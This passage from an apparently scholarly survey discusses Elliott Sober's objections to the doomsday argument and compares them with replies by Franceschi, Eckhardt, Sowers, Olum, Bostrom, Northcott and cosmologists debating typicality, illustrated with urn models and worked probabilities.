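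Franceschi then asks what in human history would correspond to the draw. God might have gathered the souls of all future humans before the first birth and drawn their ranks by lot. Franceschi concedes that there is no evidence of this or any similar process. But he thinks we can't rule it out, so he gives it a probability between 0 and 1 and concludes that a shift towards early doom "possibly" follows. He adds that a random draw will seem more plausible to someone who believes that minds are separate from bodies. This concedes Sober's point, since Sober had asked for a mechanism and Franceschi has none to offer.

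In the published version, Franceschi (2009) compares the original urn with a different one, based on an objection by William Eckhardt. This urn holds ten balls at first. After the draw, someone will add another 990 if a coin lands heads. The chance of drawing ball 5 is then 1 in 10 whatever the final total, so drawing it is no evidence about how many balls will be added. This urn is closer to the human situation if the number of future people is still undetermined. Leslie admitted that his argument would be weaker in that case.

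Franceschi finds no objective way to choose between the two urns and gives each a probability of one half. Taken literally, that even split reduces the likelihood ratio in favour of the small total from 100 to just under 2. It also relies on the Principle of Indifference, which Sober tells his readers to reject.

### Clubs joined early and late

Sober's second objection would be more damaging if it worked, because it offers evidence that (A) is false. If a person's place in the history of a species is random, it will on average fall in the middle, and the middle comes earlier in a short history than in a long one. Suppose several living species are all about 200,000 years old, and one person has belonged to each of them at some time in the past. Sober argues that, if (A) is true, the species that person belonged to earlier should tend to die out earlier.

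Nobody can run that test, so Sober uses organisations instead. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and later the American Philosophical Association. He asks the reader to suppose that they were all founded at the same time and all still exist. By Leslie's reasoning, he says, we should expect the numismatic association to end first and the philosophical association last. He thinks there is obviously no such tendency, either for organisations or for the shops people use, the cities they visit and the magazines they read. He offers no data for this, though few people would doubt it.

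The organisations have to be equally old so that differences in age don't affect the result. They all have to exist now because nobody can join an organisation after it has ended, so a late joining date guarantees a late end. Leslie claims more than this trivial connection, and Sober wants to test only the additional claim.

Sober accepts that a real correlation could arise if joining an organisation started a time bomb that would eventually destroy it, or if the joining and the bomb had a common cause. His real-life example is HIV. If an infected person has unprotected sex with one partner and later with another, that is weak evidence that the first partner will die sooner. Sober sees no evidence that his birth started a countdown for the human race, or that the two share a cause. He therefore thinks it far more plausible that the date of doomsday is independent of when he exists, except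 that doomsday can't already have happened.

The test has a flaw, however, because (A) doesn't predict the correlation that Sober looks for. Suppose that an organisation lasts D years and that one's joining date is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The organisation is now a years old, with a less than D. The chance of having joined by year t is t/D, and the chance of having joined by now is a/D. So for someone who has already joined, the chance of having done so by year t is

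$$\frac{t/D}{a/D} = \frac{t}{a}$$

D has cancelled out. Among organisations that one has already joined, the joining date is spread evenly between the founding and the present, whenever the end will come. Take two organisations that are both 50 years old:

| | Ends at age 100 | Ends at age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average joining date over its whole life | Year 50 | Year 500 |
| Chance of having joined by now | 50% | 5% |
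| Average joining date if already joined | Year 25 | Year 25 |

Sober derives his prediction from averages like those in the first row, which include people who haven't joined yet. But his sample contains only organisations that he has already joined, so the last row applies, where the difference disappears. (A) predicts no correlation in his sample, so finding none can't count against it.

The same thing happens if the draw is from a list of members instead of a span of years. Someone who is among the first n members is equally likely to hold any of those n places, however many people join later. Leslie's inequality has the same feature. The first human ever born would have just as strong evidence for the smaller of any two totals as someone born today. The evidence comes from being among the first n, and everyone in Sober's test already is.

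### Comparing joined with unjoined

A fair test would compare organisations that a person has joined with organisations of the same age that the person hasn't joined. Suppose there are 1,000 organisations of each kind in the table. If (A) holds separately for each, the person will have joined about 500 of the short-lived ones and 50 of the long-lived ones by now, so 91 per cent of the organisations they have joined will be short-lived. Among those they haven't joined, the figure will be 34 per cent. By this reasoning, the fact that someone has joined an organisation is evidence that it will be short-lived.

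That seems unlikely. Large organisations have more members and probably last longer, so the organisations people belong to may well last longer than the ones they don't. If the figures confirmed this, Sober would have the evidence he wanted against applying (A) to organisations.

The result might not carry over to humanity. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom argues that a random draw has to include everyone in the reference class. Suppose we knew of a million civilisations with 200 billion people each in total, and a million with 200 trillion each. Most people would live in the large ones, so belonging to a given civilisation would favour its being large by a factor of a thousand. Being among its first 200 billion people would favour its being small by the same factor, and the two would cancel. The same happens if one draws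 at random from all the places in all the organisations. The long-lived kind has ten times as many places, but the share that falls in the first 50 years is a tenth as large, so the draw predicts no difference between joined and unjoined organisations.

A defender of Leslie could therefore say that organisations are a poor comparison, because we know that some organisations are short-lived and others long-lived, but we have no such statistics for civilisations. Leslie himself can't easily use this defence, because he rejects Bostrom's requirement.

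The human case also has no counterpart to the organisations that someone hasn't joined. Sober existed before he joined the sailing club and could have stayed out of it, but nobody exists before becoming human and could then decline to. Everyone who can ask when humanity will end is already one of the first n.

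## How does Sober's answer compare with other answers to the doomsday argument?

Before Sober, William Eckhardt (1993, 1997) and George Sowers (2002) had also denied that birth ranks come from a random draw. Other critics accept the random draw and look for the mistake elsewhere, but each solution has its own drawback.

### Tokens that come out on time

Eckhardt's model, which Franceschi quotes, is a machine called the consecutive token dispenser. On each run it expels either 50 or 100 numbered tokens, in order, one a minute. Someone who looks after seven minutes will find token 7 on either kind of run. Both hypotheses therefore have a likelihood of 1, and the odds don't change. The tokens become informative only after the fiftieth minute, when the machine either stops or produces number 51.

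In one of Sowers's versions, the balls in the urn are blank. You take one out each minute, write 1 on the first, 2 on the second and so on, and stop at an arbitrary time. If you write 7 on the last ball, you learn how long you kept drawing, and you would have got the same result from the small urn as from the large one. His story of the boss who interrupts the count makes the same point.

Both models assume that the moment of looking doesn't depend on how many tokens or balls there are. That seems causally right for human births, since later births can't affect when an earlier one took place. But Bostrom replied to Sowers that Leslie's argument is about what to believe and needs no physical draw. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* supports him with the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant can give each door a probability of one third without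 assuming that anyone chose the prize's door at random.

Eckhardt and Sowers argued only that the sampling assumption is unjustified. Sober goes further and claims that it is testable and false. This is an advance against Gott, because Gott's formula predicts how long things last, and the records of premodern states contradict it. It adds much less against Leslie, because the organisations test doesn't test Leslie's assumption. Sober's remaining objection to Leslie is the missing mechanism, which Eckhardt and Sowers had already pointed out.

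### Cancelling the shift

Another group of critics accepts Leslie's calculation but thinks he left out a step. According to Bostrom's annotated list of papers, also headed *The Doomsday Argument*, Dennis Dieks probably had the idea first, but his original paper didn't show that the cancellation is exact. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended it in 1999. The physicist Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives the calculation in its simplest form. It relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours larger totals. For a hypothesis H on which T people ever live, and a birth rank r no greater than T,

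$$\Pr(H \mid r) \;\propto\; \Pr(H) \times T \times \frac{1}{T} \;=\; \Pr(H)$$

The factor T, the total number of people who ever live, comes from the fact that one exists at all, and the factor 1/T comes from having a particular birth rank. In Bostrom's example, the odds of 200 billion people against 200 trillion start at 5 to 95. Accounting for one's existence changes them to 5 to 95,000, and accounting for a rank of 60 billion brings them back to 5 to 95.

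Olum defends the extra factor with two thought experiments. In both, you are one of a very large pool of volunteers, each alone in a waiting room, and a fair coin decides whether the experimenter will fill ten numbered rooms or a thousand. In the first experiment, she picks volunteers at random. If she picks you, you should be 99 per cent confident that she is filling a thousand rooms, and if you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should return to even odds. In the second, she has decided in advance to include you. Being picked is then no evidence of how many rooms she is filling, and if your room is one of the first ten, you should be 99 per cent confident that she is filling only ten. Olum thinks human existence is like the first experiment, because it would be like the second only if you were bound to exist however few people there were.

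The main objection is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, which Monton (2002) restates in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*. In the story, physicists in 2100 think two theories of the universe are equally probable. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says his existence already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first.

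Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories really were equally probable beforehand. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. Monton objects that this changes the example. He finds the philosopher completely unreasonable but wants to keep the Self-Indication Assumption, so he looks for something else to cancel the factor of a trillion. Even people who don't know their birth rank know other things about themselves. Monton, for example, knew that he had been alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on 9 April 2002. If he is a random draw from all observers, his chance of being that person is 1 divided by the number of observers. This cancels the factor of a trillion, so the physicists should run their experiment.

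This works only if the two theories agree on how many people fit the description, and Monton stipulates that they do. In his annotated list, Bostrom rejects the reply because everyone finds themselves somewhere and would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their particular evidence.

The Self-Indication Assumption may not be enough to cancel the doomsday argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, allows for many groups of observers spread through space and finds that the assumption's preference for a larger total number of observers doesn't change the number expected locally. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century, with or without the assumption. Bostrom made a related point earlier in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*. If we suspect there are other civilisations but don't know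 how many are small, the doomsday argument gives us reason to think more of them are small than we had supposed.

### Choosing whom to count

Bostrom rejects the Self-Indication Assumption and instead answers the argument through the choice of reference class. Leslie thought this choice made little difference. Franceschi explains that Leslie compared it to drawing a red ball from an urn of red and green ones. You can count it as a red ball or as a red-or-green ball, and the prior probabilities will differ, but Bayes' theorem favours the smaller number either way. Leslie asked only that the class not be extremely wide or narrow.

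Olum gives an example in which the choice of reference class matters a great deal. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in ten rooms if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, heads is now 99 per cent probable, but if they don't, it is still 50 per cent. The probability of heads therefore depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees, even though you already know you aren't one.

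Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers this the doomsday argument's biggest problem. He estimates that changing the reference class could easily alter the argument's probabilities by a factor of ten. He also asks why the unit should be a person. He argues that if the unit is an intellectual community, the same reasoning makes it more likely that we will colonise the galaxy.

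*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* argues that the choice of reference class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, as long as the class is large enough for the question. In its example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to infer something about the sizes of countries. If her reference class is Wales and the United States, her birthplace is evidence that Wales has a large share of their combined population. If the class is the United Kingdom and North America, her birthplace is evidence about Wales's share of that larger population, which equals the United Kingdom's share of it multiplied by Wales's share of the United Kingdom. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The size condition matters for the doomsday argument because a question about future people presumably needs a class that includes them, whereas Bostrom avoids the argument by allowing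 a class that leaves them out.

Bostrom is closer to Sober on the use of data. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* criticizes Gott's version for ignoring what else the forecaster knows, and argues that the prior has to come from an empirical assessment of the threats to human survival. But Bostrom uses evidence only to set the prior, while Sober also wants to use it to test the sampling assumption. Bostrom thinks that assumption is reliable enough overall, because if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90 per cent of them will be right. That is true by arithmetic, so no evidence could count against it. The 90 per cent is an average, like the success rate of Gott's rule across all living species, and it doesn't tell people with a particular birth rank how likely they are to be right.

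### An asteroid with even odds

Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, asks whether the argument should change a probability that already rests on strong evidence. He doesn't dispute the sampling assumption. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will reach Earth in a few days, and they put the chance of a collision, which would certainly kill everyone, at 0.5. Northcott thinks it would be absurd for the doomsday argument to change that figure. A second asteroid with the same measured chance of hitting Mars would keep its 0.5, because hardly anyone's future depends on it. And if humanity's fate depended on a single quantum event, believers in the argument would have to contradict a law of physics. But if the argument doesn't change the figure, it is irrelevant, because it mattered only as a reason to revise such estimates.

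One could combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. Northcott supposes that the doomsday argument gives a 0.001 chance of extinction within days. If both estimates are equally certain, the combined figure is about 0.25. If the doomsday estimate has a standard deviation a hundred times as large, the combined figure is 0.49995. Northcott thinks even this tiny adjustment is a mistake.

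He assumes that the doomsday argument would lower the chance of a collision, because it predicts a future much longer than a few days, but Leslie's version would raise it. A collision now would leave the total at about 60 billion births. If survival meant a total of 600 billion, our birth rank would be ten times as probable given a collision, and the chance of a collision would rise from 50 to 91 per cent. That increase is no easier to believe than the decrease he assumes, so the dilemma remains.

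Northcott and Sober both want data to settle the matter, but they want different data. Northcott's astronomers measure the threat itself, and their result would override the doomsday argument even if its sampling assumption were sound. Sober wants evidence about that assumption. Northcott's approach is more convincing for the asteroid than for the next thousand years, since nobody can estimate humanity's chances over that period nearly as precisely. Northcott accepts that the doomsday argument can be of interest only where the empirical estimates are uncertain.

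### Can Sober do without a rule?

Sober says we shouldn't treat our place in history as a random draw, but he offers no other rule for someone who is unsure of their place. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that this leaves him with the doomsday argument. If a larger population doesn't make your existence more likely, then being among the first 100 billion people is a million times as probable in a history of 100 billion people as in one of 100 quadrillion. Only the Self-Indication Assumption supplies a factor of a million to cancel this shift toward the shorter history.

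The paper also considers the view that nobody could have been born at a different time. It replies that you can still be unsure when you were born. Someone who believes that everything happens by necessity should still suspect cheating when a poker player gets ten royal flushes in a row. The paper calls it parochial to leave future people out of the reference class, and says that doing so ignores the fact that only the short history guarantees an early position.

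The paper uses the doomsday argument's odd consequences as evidence against it and in support of the Self-Indication Assumption. In one example, a device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity faces few other threats and would otherwise have a vast future, a believer in the doomsday argument should expect 47 to come up.

Sober would object to the factor of a million because it depends on the assumption that a person is equally likely to appear anywhere in the long history. But as in the amnesia chamber, that assumption affects only the size of the shift, not whether a shift occurs.

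Sober could refuse to give any probability to being early. That would stop the argument, but it would also undermine his own conclusion that the date of doomsday is independent of when he exists, since independence is a claim about probabilities. Or he could say that each birth has the same tiny chance of producing him, however many births come later. His birth rank would then be no evidence about doomsday, as he wants. But a history with a thousand times as many births would give him a thousand times the chance of existing at some point. This is the Self-Indication Assumption again, and it brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem.

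Sober's independence claim is a workable answer for people who know when they were born, which is nearly everyone who asks about doomsday. Extending it to people who don't know their position brings in the drawbacks of one of the rival answers.

### Are we typical?

Cosmologists face a version of this problem when they ask what observers in a very large universe should expect to see. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) took a position close to Sober's, though they didn't cite him. They imagine one theory that predicts huge numbers of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and another that predicts none. Someone who reasons as a random intelligent being in the solar system will multiply the probability of each theory by H/(H + J), where H is the number of humans and J is the number of jovians the theory predicts, and can then nearly rule out the first theory without looking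 at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy", because we know that we exist but have no evidence that a random process selected us. They would allow a preference for theories that make us typical, as long as it is explicit in the prior.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, reply that science can't do without typicality. Suppose L laboratories across the universe run the same experiment, and a theory gives some result a small probability ε in each of them. The chance that at least one laboratory gets that result is 1 − (1 − ε)^L, which is close to 1 if L is large enough. If we could use only the fact that the result occurred somewhere, we could never reject the theory without knowing how many laboratories there were. They conclude that the assumption of typicality is sound, because science has succeeded by treating our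 laboratories as typical.

This is the kind of empirical defence Sober asks for, but it supports typicality where a chance process produces the results, and Sober already accepts urn models in such cases. It doesn't show that our birth ranks are typical of all the ranks there will ever be. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), the physicist Don Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical. He instead requires each theory's probabilities for all possible observations to add up to one.

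Srednicki and Hartle later proposed testing the assumption that we are typical together with the theory. As *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) explains, they test a "framework", which combines a model of the universe, a way of assigning probabilities within it, a choice of what to take as given, and an assumption about how typical we are. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) found that, for a fixed theory, assuming we are typical makes our observations more probable. When the theory can vary too, a different assumption about typicality may do better.

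This approach leaves the doomsday question open. Suppose that under one framework there will be 100 billion people and we are typical of all of them. Under another, there will be 100 trillion and we are typical of only the first 100 billion. Both give our birth rank a probability of 1 in 100 billion, so our rank doesn't favor either framework, and the choice between them depends on their priors.

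### How much notice the paper received

Sober thanked Bostrom, Leslie and Monton for comments on the paper, so leading figures in the debate knew of it early. Few authors have answered it at length. Monton and Kierland replied to the part about Gott. In 2002, Franceschi wrote of an "Eckhardt-Sowers-Sober analysis". In his published version, he answers the point about the missing mechanism but doesn't discuss the organisations test.

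Elsewhere the paper mostly appears in lists. Bostrom, in his annotated list, describes it in one sentence as attacking both versions of the argument. Northcott cites it in a footnote and stays neutral. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, names it among fifteen works on the argument's strengths and weaknesses. He then makes a similar objection of his own, that Copernican uniformity doesn't apply to "a collection of ranked people and their ideas".
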